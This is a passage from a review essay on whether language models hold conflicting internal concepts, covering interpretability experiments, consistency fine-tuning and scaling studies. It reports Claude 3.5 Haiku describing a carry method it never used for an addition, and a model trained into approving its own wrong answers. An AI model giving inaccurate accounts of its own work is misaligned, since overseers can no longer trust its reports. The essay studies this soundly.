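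The network trained to draw the skull gets every pixel right even though its representations are fractured. Perfect outputs therefore don't guarantee well-organised representations, and a network can be fractured without contradicting itself. It could hold two copies of a concept that agree on every question anyone asks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two representations can match in their outputs yet respond differently to interventions. Fracture would produce contradictions only where the copies diverge, which Kumar and colleagues expect mainly where training data are sparse.

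The result may not fully carry over to language models. A network trained to draw a single skull sees every pixel during training, so it gains little from using one rule for both halves. A language model can't memorise every sentence it will meet, so it benefits more from reusing rules. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry, but they leave that experiment for future work.

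Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the training algorithm is the only cause. When other researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce specific Picbreeder pictures, they got much more bloated networks. In the ancestry of the bred skull, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later pictures inherited it. But language models learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that this leads the models to develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus.

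Kumar and colleagues' direct evidence about language models is behavioural. In all three trials of each problem, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got ten when it added three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They call this "clear evidence" of fracture, which is too strong, because GPT-3 might have used one adding mechanism that received worse inputs from the sentence about animals.

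In another example, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the corresponding words in a sentence. The tasks aren't equivalent, though, because changing a word can make its neighbour ungrammatical, which can't happen in a list of numbers. Changing "I" to "You" in "I am coming" makes "am" ungrammatical, and GPT-4o wrongly changed "am" as well.

GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that the underlying representation may still be fractured, as it is in the network trained to draw the skull, which produces the right image anyway. They could be right, but if neither right nor wrong answers can count against the hypothesis, we can test it only by examining the model's internal representations.

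### One concept in three languages

In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) make the even broader claim that transformers trained on tokens fail to form globally consistent representations. The evidence from inside Claude 3.5 Haiku is hard to reconcile with a claim this general.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. If the model had learned an unconnected habit for each language, they should have found three separate sets of features. The computation they traced had three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer.

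They then changed the parts one at a time:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, and it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that track the prompt's language, and it gave the same answer in the new language.

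A model with separate French and English concepts of an opposite wouldn't respond this way to features from an English prompt. The sharing was incomplete, though. Only ten of the 27 features had a large influence on the answer in all three languages, and the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answers changed. Features overlapped most between translations of the same paragraph in the middle layers, while the first and last layers remained specific to each language.

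Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their successes. Their results show that a language model can use the same representation of a concept across very different inputs, but not how often it does. Prompts on which a model uses several separate representations of a concept might be harder to interpret, and so less likely to appear in the paper.

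### Adding 36 and 59

Both sides can cite the same experiment on addition. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. The first path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The second computes only the last digit, but does so exactly. It uses a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, responding to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promoting answers that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. This method works whenever the rough estimate is within five of the correct sum.

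The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the calculation in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before and no carrying.

Kumar and colleagues cite the rough path as a sign of fracture because it relies on rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers instead of one algorithm for all of them. But they define fracture as using separate mechanisms for the same job in different contexts, and the last-digit feature is a single mechanism reused across contexts.

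Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year of publication. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. At least in this case, the later model uses the same feature for plain sums and for citations, although GPT-3's trouble with chickens might suggest that a model adds separately in each context.

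The two paths supply different information about the same answer, so they don't conflict. A person might similarly estimate a bill to the nearest ten pounds and work out the pennies exactly.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's calculation and its explanation to two separate kinds of learning. In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by predicting answers. This finding supports Zhang's idea of a split between explaining and doing better than his own clusters do, because the team identified the features that did the adding.

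This is probably not a conflict within one concept. Carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit are both valid ways to add, and here they give the same sum. In the notation of interpretations, both correspond to the same function $f^*$, which accepts 95 and rejects everything else. The model adds 36 and 59 correctly but is wrong about how it did so. Similarly, a fluent speaker might wrongly explain a sentence that came naturally by quoting a half-remembered school rule, and we wouldn't say that the speaker has two grammars.

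Two separate skills can still produce contradictions. If the rough path were off by six, the model might print 85 or 105, then contradict that answer when it checks the sum by writing out the carrying method. This would count as incoherence, but it would come from a slip in one method while the other was accurate, and the model would have no mistaken idea of addition.

### A representation for reporting

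In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied the same separation in more recent Claude models. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it, while the rest runs automatically. The researchers looked for something that plays this role in a language model. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

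They measured how a small change in $h$ at a given layer affects what the network is likely to write, either immediately or later. Averaged over a thousand prompts, this gives a matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ the position of the change and $t'$ the position of its effect. From this matrix they obtained, for every token in the vocabulary, a direction in $h$ that makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. They could then read off which words were strongly present, or exchange two of them, such as "spider" and "ant", and leave the rest of $h$ alone.

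Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the prompt, but when the researchers swapped the model's internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time.

Another experiment tested whether several tasks use the same representation. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded 76 times (40 percent), or 101 times (53 percent) at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers in some other format. These results are good evidence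 that different tasks often share a representation, and equally good evidence that this method doesn't capture everything the tasks use.

Another experiment bears more directly on contradictions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity while it processed the question. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted into the text.

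After the intervention, the model would call a passage French but continue it in Spanish. One weakness is that the researchers changed only the activity on the question, so the model could still pick up the Spanish from the passage. A second experiment avoids this by changing the activity at every position. The model read text with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers replaced every line length in the forties with one in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 65 instead of 46. When it continued the text, it still broke the lines where it had before.

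So a model can encode one quantity in two ways, and use one encoding to report it and the other to act on it. The second premise requires this arrangement. Having two encodings makes a conflict possible, but it doesn't make one likely. In normal operation, the two encodings agreed, and the model reported 46 and broke its lines at about the right place. They disagreed only when the researchers forced them to.

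All the main experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. But *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### What direct evidence would look like

Mancoridis and colleagues inferred conflicting representations from contradictory outputs. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model generates something that depends on a concept and then evaluates it. Such tests can find contradictions worth explaining, but a model's evaluation can conflict with what it generated for at least two reasons even if it has only one representation of the concept.

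One explanation is that writing and judging are different skills. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares them to recall and recognition in people, which psychologists have long thought rely on partly distinct mechanisms. A model verifying a fact usually has to choose between only two tokens, "true" and "false", while a model producing one has to choose each token in a sequence from its full vocabulary and can go wrong at each step.

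A model's choice of words also depends on more than correctness. As *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out, a model asked to name a noble gas will write "helium" far more often than "oganesson", although a good judge would accept both.

Several studies have found the right information inside a model that gives a wrong answer. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve the right value from about 50 candidates. On the trials it got wrong, a probe of its final layer still identified the right value 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

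*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested how well probes of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the model's own answers identified the capabilities a query required. Only the probes were fully correct on 29.6 percent of queries, and only the model's answers were on 3.6 percent. The comparison favours the probes, since researchers fit them to labelled data while the model was given only four examples. Interventions provide a partial check. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs* (2025) improved a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by shifting its predictions towards the knowledge encoded inside it.

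A model's verdicts can also leave out information it holds internally. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe of internal activity predicted which mistakes the model could correct, while the model's own verdict on its answer predicted this no better than chance. So when GPT-4o says that two words don't rhyme, its answer doesn't fully show how it represents them.

These gaps seem to vary between models rather than being a fixed property of transformers. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared models' implicit accuracy on linguistic questions with their accuracy when they had to state a judgement. Llama 3 was about 22 percentage points more accurate implicitly, while Google's Gemma 4 was about 6 points more accurate when it stated its judgement.

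This suggests a third explanation for potemkins: the model has one adequate concept that sometimes fails to control the output. The taxi-route model is a clear case, since it gave inconsistent answers about routes it had correctly encoded as ending at the same intersection. To show that a model holds conflicting concepts, researchers would need to establish more than inconsistent answers, and they could do so with existing tools.

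Researchers would start with a contradiction that survives repeated sampling, such as a model that reliably writes "soft" to rhyme with "out" in a poem but reliably rejects the rhyme when asked about it. They would fit a probe for rhyme while the model judged pairs of words, then apply it as the model filled the gap in the poem. If the probe indicated that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out", the model would have encoded the right information and written the word anyway, which isn't a conflict between concepts. If the probe indicated a rhyme, that would be a first sign of conflict. If it gave no clear reading, the model might just encode rhyme in different formats for the two tasks, as Sonnet 4.5 does with line lengths.

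Researchers would need to intervene on the model's representations to tell whether it has one concept of rhyme or two. If changing one representation altered the model's writing but not its judgments of rhyme, changing another did the reverse, and the two gave different results for "soft" and other words across many poems, that would be direct evidence of two conflicting representations. If changing a single representation altered both the writing and the judgments, the model would have a shared concept, and the fault would lie in how it used that concept.

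Researchers can already do part of this for rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often activates candidate rhyme words before it starts a line. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned rhyme word "fight" with "light" in Sonnet 4.5, and the line's ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". Neither team then asked the model to judge the rhyme it had written.

There seems to be no published study of a model's internal activity during a potemkin. Four of the models in the original experiments (Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) have public weights, so researchers can examine them, but finding suitable concepts is harder. Gurnee and colleagues' basic method covers only concepts that a single token can name, and "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy" need several. Researchers also need to know which answers are right, so perfect rhyme would be a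 better place to start than either, because they can check it against a pronouncing dictionary.

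## Whether contradictions shrink with scale and training

Researchers can test the critics' third premise without looking inside a model. If self-contradiction comes from the transformer or from how developers train it, the contradiction rate should stay high in larger models and after more training. Several teams have trained models specifically to contradict themselves less and measured the rate before and after. The evidence about scale is weaker, because the best-known studies comparing larger and smaller models don't measure contradiction about a concept.

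### Training on answers that a model endorses

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked "what is 7+8" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example and measures how common such contradictions are.

Li and colleagues used two methods to test whether a model agrees with its own answers, both designed so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by always answering "correct". For some tasks, they asked the model for both right answers and deliberately wrong ones, and counted it as consistent if it later labeled the right ones true and the wrong ones false. For others, they showed the model its answer and an alternative in random order and asked it to choose. Guessing scores about 50 percent with either method.

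The six tasks were sums, trivia questions, rewriting a sentence in a given style, replying safely to harmful questions, writing in the voice of a persona, and a puzzle called plan arithmetic. In one such puzzle, the model has to change a single number on the left of 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to make the total 52, which it can do by changing the 4 to a 1.

Li and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor GPT-3.5, at 79.1 percent. The difference comes entirely from the persona task, on which GPT-4 scored 52 percent and GPT-3.5 about 80. On the other four tasks with results for both models, GPT-4 averaged 82 percent and GPT-3.5 averaged 79. The choice of tasks therefore determined whether the newer model seemed to contradict itself less. Alpaca-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, scored only 59.9 percent.

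Li and colleagues then tried to make Alpaca more consistent with a method they call consistency fine-tuning:

1. Put questions to the model and record its answers.
2. Ask the same model to judge each answer, and record its verdicts.
3. Discard every pair in which the verdict contradicts the answer.
4. Train the original model on the remaining pairs, so that it becomes more likely to give those answers and those verdicts.
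5. Use the newly trained model to produce a fresh set of pairs, and repeat.

No step requires anyone to know the right answers. Alpaca's average consistency rose from 65.1 percent to 85.9 after one round, 93.0 after two and 94.1 after three. It started above 59.9 percent mainly because the researchers now let it work step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. They also trained a control model on all the pairs, including the contradictory ones, and its consistency stayed at about 63 percent, so the gain came from discarding contradictions rather than from practice at the tasks.

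Alpaca was a transformer before and after this training, so the result is strong evidence against blaming the architecture. If $m$ is the lowest contradiction rate that transformer training can reach, these results put it at no more than about 6 percent on these tasks. They don't show that scale alone would have worked, because consistency fine-tuning arguably isn't "more of the same". It directly rewards agreement, and ordinary next-token prediction doesn't.

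Some of the gain carried over to material outside the training data. Consistency rose from 71 to 86 percent on a different set of trivia questions, from 66 to 87 percent on new writing styles, and from 75 to 90 percent on new categories of harmful questions. Li and colleagues describe the new styles as unseen tasks, but making a sentence more insightful is very similar to making it more humorous. A harder test would be to train a model on trivia and check whether it became more consistent at arithmetic.

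### How a model can become consistently wrong

A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong if it makes the same mistake twice. If ChatGPT had answered "16" and then confirmed that 7+8=16, it would have passed a consistency test. Training for consistency can therefore make a model worse, so researchers have to measure accuracy as well.

There is a statistical reason to hope that accuracy will improve. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability $a$ and its verdicts with probability $b$, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Among the answers it approves, the odds of being right are

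$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

If both probabilities are 70 percent, about 84 percent of the approved answers will be right. Training on these answers gives the model better examples than it usually produces. On the trivia task, Li and colleagues found that consistent examples were about 10 percent more accurate than inconsistent ones.

But the errors may well not be independent when the same model writes and judges the outputs. A model with a stable misconception about haikus would approve all the bad ones it wrote, so the filter would keep them, and further training on them would reinforce the misconception.

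Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers and verdicts separately to check whether their method was making models consistently wrong. On the persona task, the share of good answers rose from 42 to 84 percent after three rounds, and the accuracy of verdicts rose from 82 percent to almost 100. On sums, answers improved from 67 to 73 percent and verdicts from 74 to 83. They conclude that their method avoids the problem, and the figures for most tasks support this.

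Plan arithmetic looks like an exception. The first three columns of figures below are the paper's measurements. The last column is the consistency we would expect if the model judged its own answers as accurately as it judged the test items.

| Stage | Answers right | Verdicts right | Measured consistency | Expected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 97% | 71% | 71% |
| Round 1 | 63% | 97% | 82% | 79% |
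| Round 2 | 63% | 95% | 97% | 78% |
| Round 3 | 48% | 96% | 97% | 72% |

The expected figure is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}b,$$

where the first half covers requests for a right answer and the second half covers requests for a wrong one. It assumes that the model's deliberately wrong answers really were wrong.

Before training, the model often failed the puzzle and nearly always judged its failed attempts to be wrong, which accounts for almost all its contradictions. After three rounds of training, it still failed more than half of the puzzles, but its judgments matched its answers 97 percent of the time. It had most likely learned to approve its own failed attempts, although differences in the prompts used for each measurement might explain part of the gap. If so, the original contradictions were useful because they showed that the model could recognise its mistakes,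 and training removed that warning even though the model kept making mistakes.

The method also worked less well on a smaller model. With Alpaca-7B, consistency on the style task rose from 61 to 82 percent, but the quality of the rewritten sentences fell slightly. Li and colleagues suspect that the smaller model was so inaccurate to begin with that even the pairs that passed the filter were poor.

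### Measuring agreement by degrees

A yes-or-no test of consistency only covers answers that a model gives. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's judgements also match the probabilities it gives to other possible answers. Google's small model Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" as the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Conversely, it agreed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of".

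For each possible answer, the researchers compared two scores:

$$l_G = \log \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad l_V = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model produces the answer, and $P(\text{yes})$ is the probability that it endorses the answer when asked. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across many questions and answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score for endorsing an answer rose exactly in line with the score for producing it.

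To raise the correlation, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers to give a higher probability of "yes" to the answer it was more likely to produce. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(u_w - u_l)$, where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-probabilities of "yes" for the more and less likely answers, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the answer the model is more likely to produce also gets the higher probability of "yes".

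The correlation rose by 0.318 on average across the models and tasks. The paper's abstract describes this as closing the gap by 31.8 percent, but that does not mean contradictions fell by 31.8 percent. On questions about categories, such as whether a bee is an insect, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, while its accuracy hardly changed.

On trivia questions, the same training made Gemma more consistent but much less accurate. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers it endorsed fell from 64 to 40 percent, and the share it ranked among its hundred most likely answers fell from 89 to 45 percent. The paper's abstract doesn't mention these losses, and its conclusion calls the loss of accuracy mild. That fits the Llama models, which lost little accuracy in answering these questions, but not Gemma.

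The trivia data also contained only correct answers. A model that always output "yes" would accept them all, so this test can't show whether a model has become better at rejecting wrong answers. Testing that requires both right and wrong answers, which Li and colleagues had for most of their tasks.

The results on transfer are mixed too. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on trivia by about 0.20, but training it on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by the same amount. If the training had taught Gemma to match its verdicts to its answers in general, we would expect both correlations to rise. Training Llama 3.2 on trivia, by contrast, left its correlation on categories almost unchanged.

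Rodriguez and colleagues also tried an adapted version of consistency fine-tuning on Gemma, but it lowered the correlation on categories from 0.76 to 0.73. The method had worked well on one measure of self-agreement but did not improve another, which is a reason not to treat consistency as a single quantity.

### The part of the gap that isn't contradiction

Some of the gap between what models write and what they endorse comes from how researchers measure it. For example, a model may rarely name oganesson when asked for a noble gas, but rightly accept it as one. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez and colleagues propose a correction. They compare how likely the model is to produce a given answer when asked for a correct one and when asked for an incorrect one.

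Suppose a model names helium with probability 0.5 when asked for a noble gas and 0.005 when asked for something that isn't one. For oganesson, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001. The model is 500 times more likely to name helium than oganesson when asked for a noble gas, but the ratio of the two probabilities is 100 for both, so they count as equally good answers on the corrected measure.

The team derived the correction from an ideal agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong when asked for a right one, or the reverse. For such an agent,

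$$\log \frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \log p_G - \log p_{G'} + \log r,$$

where $p_V$ is its confidence that an answer is correct, and $p_G$ and $p_{G'}$ are the probabilities that it gives the answer when asked for a right or wrong one. The last term depends on how often the agent would choose those words in each case. The team can't measure it, so they assume that $r$ is close to 1, which makes the term close to zero.

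Before any training, correcting for frequency closed part of the gap, but a substantial gap remained in every case. A simpler version of the correction subtracts how likely a text is without a question. It raised Gemma-2-9B's correlation on a test of following instructions from 0.16 to 0.44. But on a programming test with the larger Gemma 4 31B, it lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the version that asks for wrong answers raised it from 0.34 to 0.39.

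The team then trained models to rank answers by the corrected score in the same order as their verdicts. This reverses the direction of RankAlign, which trained verdicts to match answers. The reversal suits the team's chosen tasks, because models were better at judging answers than at writing them. On the programming test, Gemma 4's correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.76, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose by at least 14 percentage points.

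These results show that consistency and accuracy can improve together, but agreement may not have produced the improvement by itself, because the training also used some answers with known labels. The team discarded any labelled pair that would have pushed the model towards a wrong answer or away from a right one, which directly helped keep it from becoming consistently wrong. They also scored fixed lists of answers and didn't test whether the model's own first choice improved, so it is unclear whether the trained models would contradict themselves less in an ordinary conversation.

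*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* describes a related method, which trains models to prefer answers that recur across many attempts at the same problem. After this training, Llama-3 8B did better on a set of logic puzzles than Llama-3 70B, a model nearly nine times its size. The comparison measures accuracy rather than contradiction, but it shows that a change in training can matter more than a large difference in scale.

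Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make this kind of training much more general. They trace several faults, including confident wrong answers and incomplete logical generalisation, to the practice of specifying and evaluating each output separately. The critics make a similar complaint, that the training loss has no term for agreement. But Pres and colleagues treat this practice as a choice developers can change, and argue that many existing techniques already optimise some form of consistency.

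### Preferences in larger models

None of these training studies isolates the effect of model size. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences between outcomes fit together, which is a different kind of consistency. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of numerical values, or utilities, can represent its preferences. They report that language models have coherent preferences, and that coherence is greater in larger models.

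This finding is evidence that scale reduces at least one kind of incoherence. But coherent preferences aren't hard to achieve. A model that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would never produce a cycle. Even a model that chose at random would produce cycles in only a quarter of cases, because two of the eight possible results of comparing three outcomes in pairs are cycles.

Forced choices are also hard to interpret because they may be arbitrary. GPT-4o's choices about which country's citizens to save, for example, may have been. A model with no preference may choose out of habit, such as by picking the first option. If larger models have steadier habits, their choices could look more coherent even if their values are no better organised.

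Consistent preferences also don't guarantee consistent use of concepts. A model could rank a thousand outcomes without any cycles and still write "soft" to rhyme with "out", then classify the two words as not rhyming.

### The variance share of errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* seems to point the other way, because it reports that larger models are sometimes more "incoherent" in the study's technical sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

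$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

Bias recurs in every attempt, while variance changes between them. The ratio doesn't measure whether a model's answers about one concept contradict each other.

An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$, and we score a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the total error is $1-p$, so the error-incoherence is $p$. If a larger model answers the question correctly 90 percent of the time instead of 60, its error-incoherence rises from 60 to 90 percent.

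Yet the larger model gives more consistent answers. Its variance is 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the smaller model. The chance that two answers from the same model disagree is twice the variance, so it falls from 48 to 18 percent. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when self-contradiction falls substantially.

The measure can also fall as a model improves. Suppose a small model answers each of 100 easy questions correctly 80 percent of the time, while a larger one always gets the same 98 right and the other two wrong. The small model's error-incoherence is 80 percent, while the larger model's is zero because all its errors are systematic.

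Hägele and colleagues tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions, which they sorted by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions, but error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In a later summary of *The Hot Mess of AI*, the team states that bias and variance both fall as models grow, so the result concerns which falls faster.

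The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

The most consistent finding is that variance made up a larger share of models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all from 2025, on science questions, programming and safety tests. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had higher error-incoherence, though their accuracy was about the same.

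*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the correlation between longer reasoning and incoherence. On many questions, a long argument might justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, the correlation would reflect the questions and be weak evidence about the models. This objection doesn't dispute the correlation, but it weakens the claim that longer reasoning causes the incoherence.

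The claim about size attracted stronger criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argued that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He also objected that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent, although it would almost never make a mistake.

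In one reply, the research team accepted that the word "incoherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the findings on size by pointing out that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a clear positive relationship. But those two are the experiment with small transformers and a survey in which people judged how intelligent and coherent various animals, organisations, people and AI models seemed. The third, the only one that measured actual language models, gave mixed results. The team's revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

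*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that even the variance part of the error combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies. A critic of language models therefore can't use the hot mess paper to show that contradictions survive scaling. That paper's conclusion that scale alone probably won't eliminate error-incoherence is about the make-up of the remaining errors, which could stay the same even if those errors became very rare.

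### Comparing models across the years

Published contradiction rates can't be compared across papers to tell whether the problem has got worse or almost disappeared, because the tests cover different material. Li and colleagues' 2023 test consists largely of sums, trivia and rewriting, and GPT-4 contradicted itself on about 24 percent of the items. The 2025 Potemkin paper uses literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32 percent of the examples in that paper, and o3-mini on 1.5 percent.

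The results for models from 2026 are just as hard to compare. Graham and colleagues found very little variation in repeated answers to clear questions, while Beger and colleagues found that leading models often broke rules for which they had written correct programs. Gemma 4's judgments of computer programs correlated only weakly with how likely it was to write them. None of these studies used the same test of self-contradiction on several generations of one model family.

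Even a fixed test wouldn't isolate the effect of scale in commercial models. Developers change a model's size, data and later training all at once, and *The Future of Facts* points out that they rarely disclose how. For that reason, the paper uses controlled training experiments to study the gap between generating and verifying facts. Researchers could study contradictions similarly by training models of several sizes on identical data and giving them the same test.

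Researchers would also have to separate falling contradiction rates from rising accuracy. Independent errors in 20 percent of answers and 20 percent of verdicts would be enough to produce a contradiction rate of 32 percent, as with GPT-4o's score in the Potemkin paper. If both error rates fell to 5 percent, the contradiction rate would fall to 9.5 percent, so greater accuracy could account for the whole of a drop that size. To find out whether the model's concepts had become more unified, researchers would need to compare each generation's measured rate with the rate expected from accuracy alone. A rate that stayed well above the expected one would support the critics' view that separate rules govern writing and judging. A rate well below it would suggest that the model makes the same mistakes in both roles.

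The argument about AGI may depend only on whether contradictions become rare, not on whether this happens because a model's concepts become unified or because each separate skill becomes more accurate. The cause matters more for predicting how the model will answer unfamiliar questions, where two separately learned skills could again produce contradictory answers.

Some consistency tests can be scored without knowing the right answers. If a model gives a 70 percent chance that a team will win a match and a 40 percent chance that it won't, the forecasts are incoherent whatever the result. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues that looked for similar logical inconsistencies in chess evaluations, sports forecasts and legal judgements. Researchers could repeat such tests on each new generation of models with new questions, including ones whose answers nobody knows yet. They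 would still have to score the forecasts against the eventual results, because a model that answered "50 percent" to every question would pass the consistency test even though its forecasts were uninformative.

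## Whether reasoning steps and tools repair contradictions

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of work before it produces each token. When GPT-4o picks the missing word in the poem, it has to handle sound, meaning and metre in a single pass through those layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can spread the work over many passes, for example by listing words that rhyme with "out" and then choosing one that suits the sentence. A model with tools can have another program check its choice. Critics who think self-contradiction is permanent have to explain why it would persist despite written reasoning and tools.

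### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied function composition, applying one function to the result of another. In one of their examples, a prompt lists each person's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and then each person's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and the model has to give the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single transformer layer can't answer such questions reliably if the lists are long enough.

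The proof measures how much information the layer can carry. When it processes the question, each attention head takes a weighted average over all the earlier tokens at once. At that point, the layer hasn't yet worked out that John's mother is Helen, so it can't pick out Helen's profession. It would have to carry the whole list of professions forward, and an average has limited room. With $H$ heads that each return $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, at most $H(d+1)p$ bits about the professions get through. A full list for $n$ people with $n$ possible professions takes $n \log_2 n$ bits, so the layer must sometimes fail when

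$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p.$$

A layer with 96 heads, each of which returns 128 numbers of 16 bits, reaches the limit at about 14,400 people. With 20,000 people and random lists, the theorem guarantees that the layer will get at least 10 percent of the questions wrong.

A two-layer model can avoid this problem by finding Helen in the first layer and her profession in the second. But *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to deeper models using longer chains of functions. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar one-layer result for state-space models, a rival design, so the weakness isn't limited to transformers.

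Other theorems show that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class Zhang relied on in his argument about multiplication. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) give the intuition in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Some problems require a system to feed each result into the next step, and a single pass can do this only as many times as the model has layers. One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer that answers immediately can find the ball's final position for lists of every length.

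Written steps remove this obstacle. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only ever has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much such steps add as the input gets longer:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, transformers gain little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, they can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups.
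- If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, they can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if the number of reasoning steps is unlimited.

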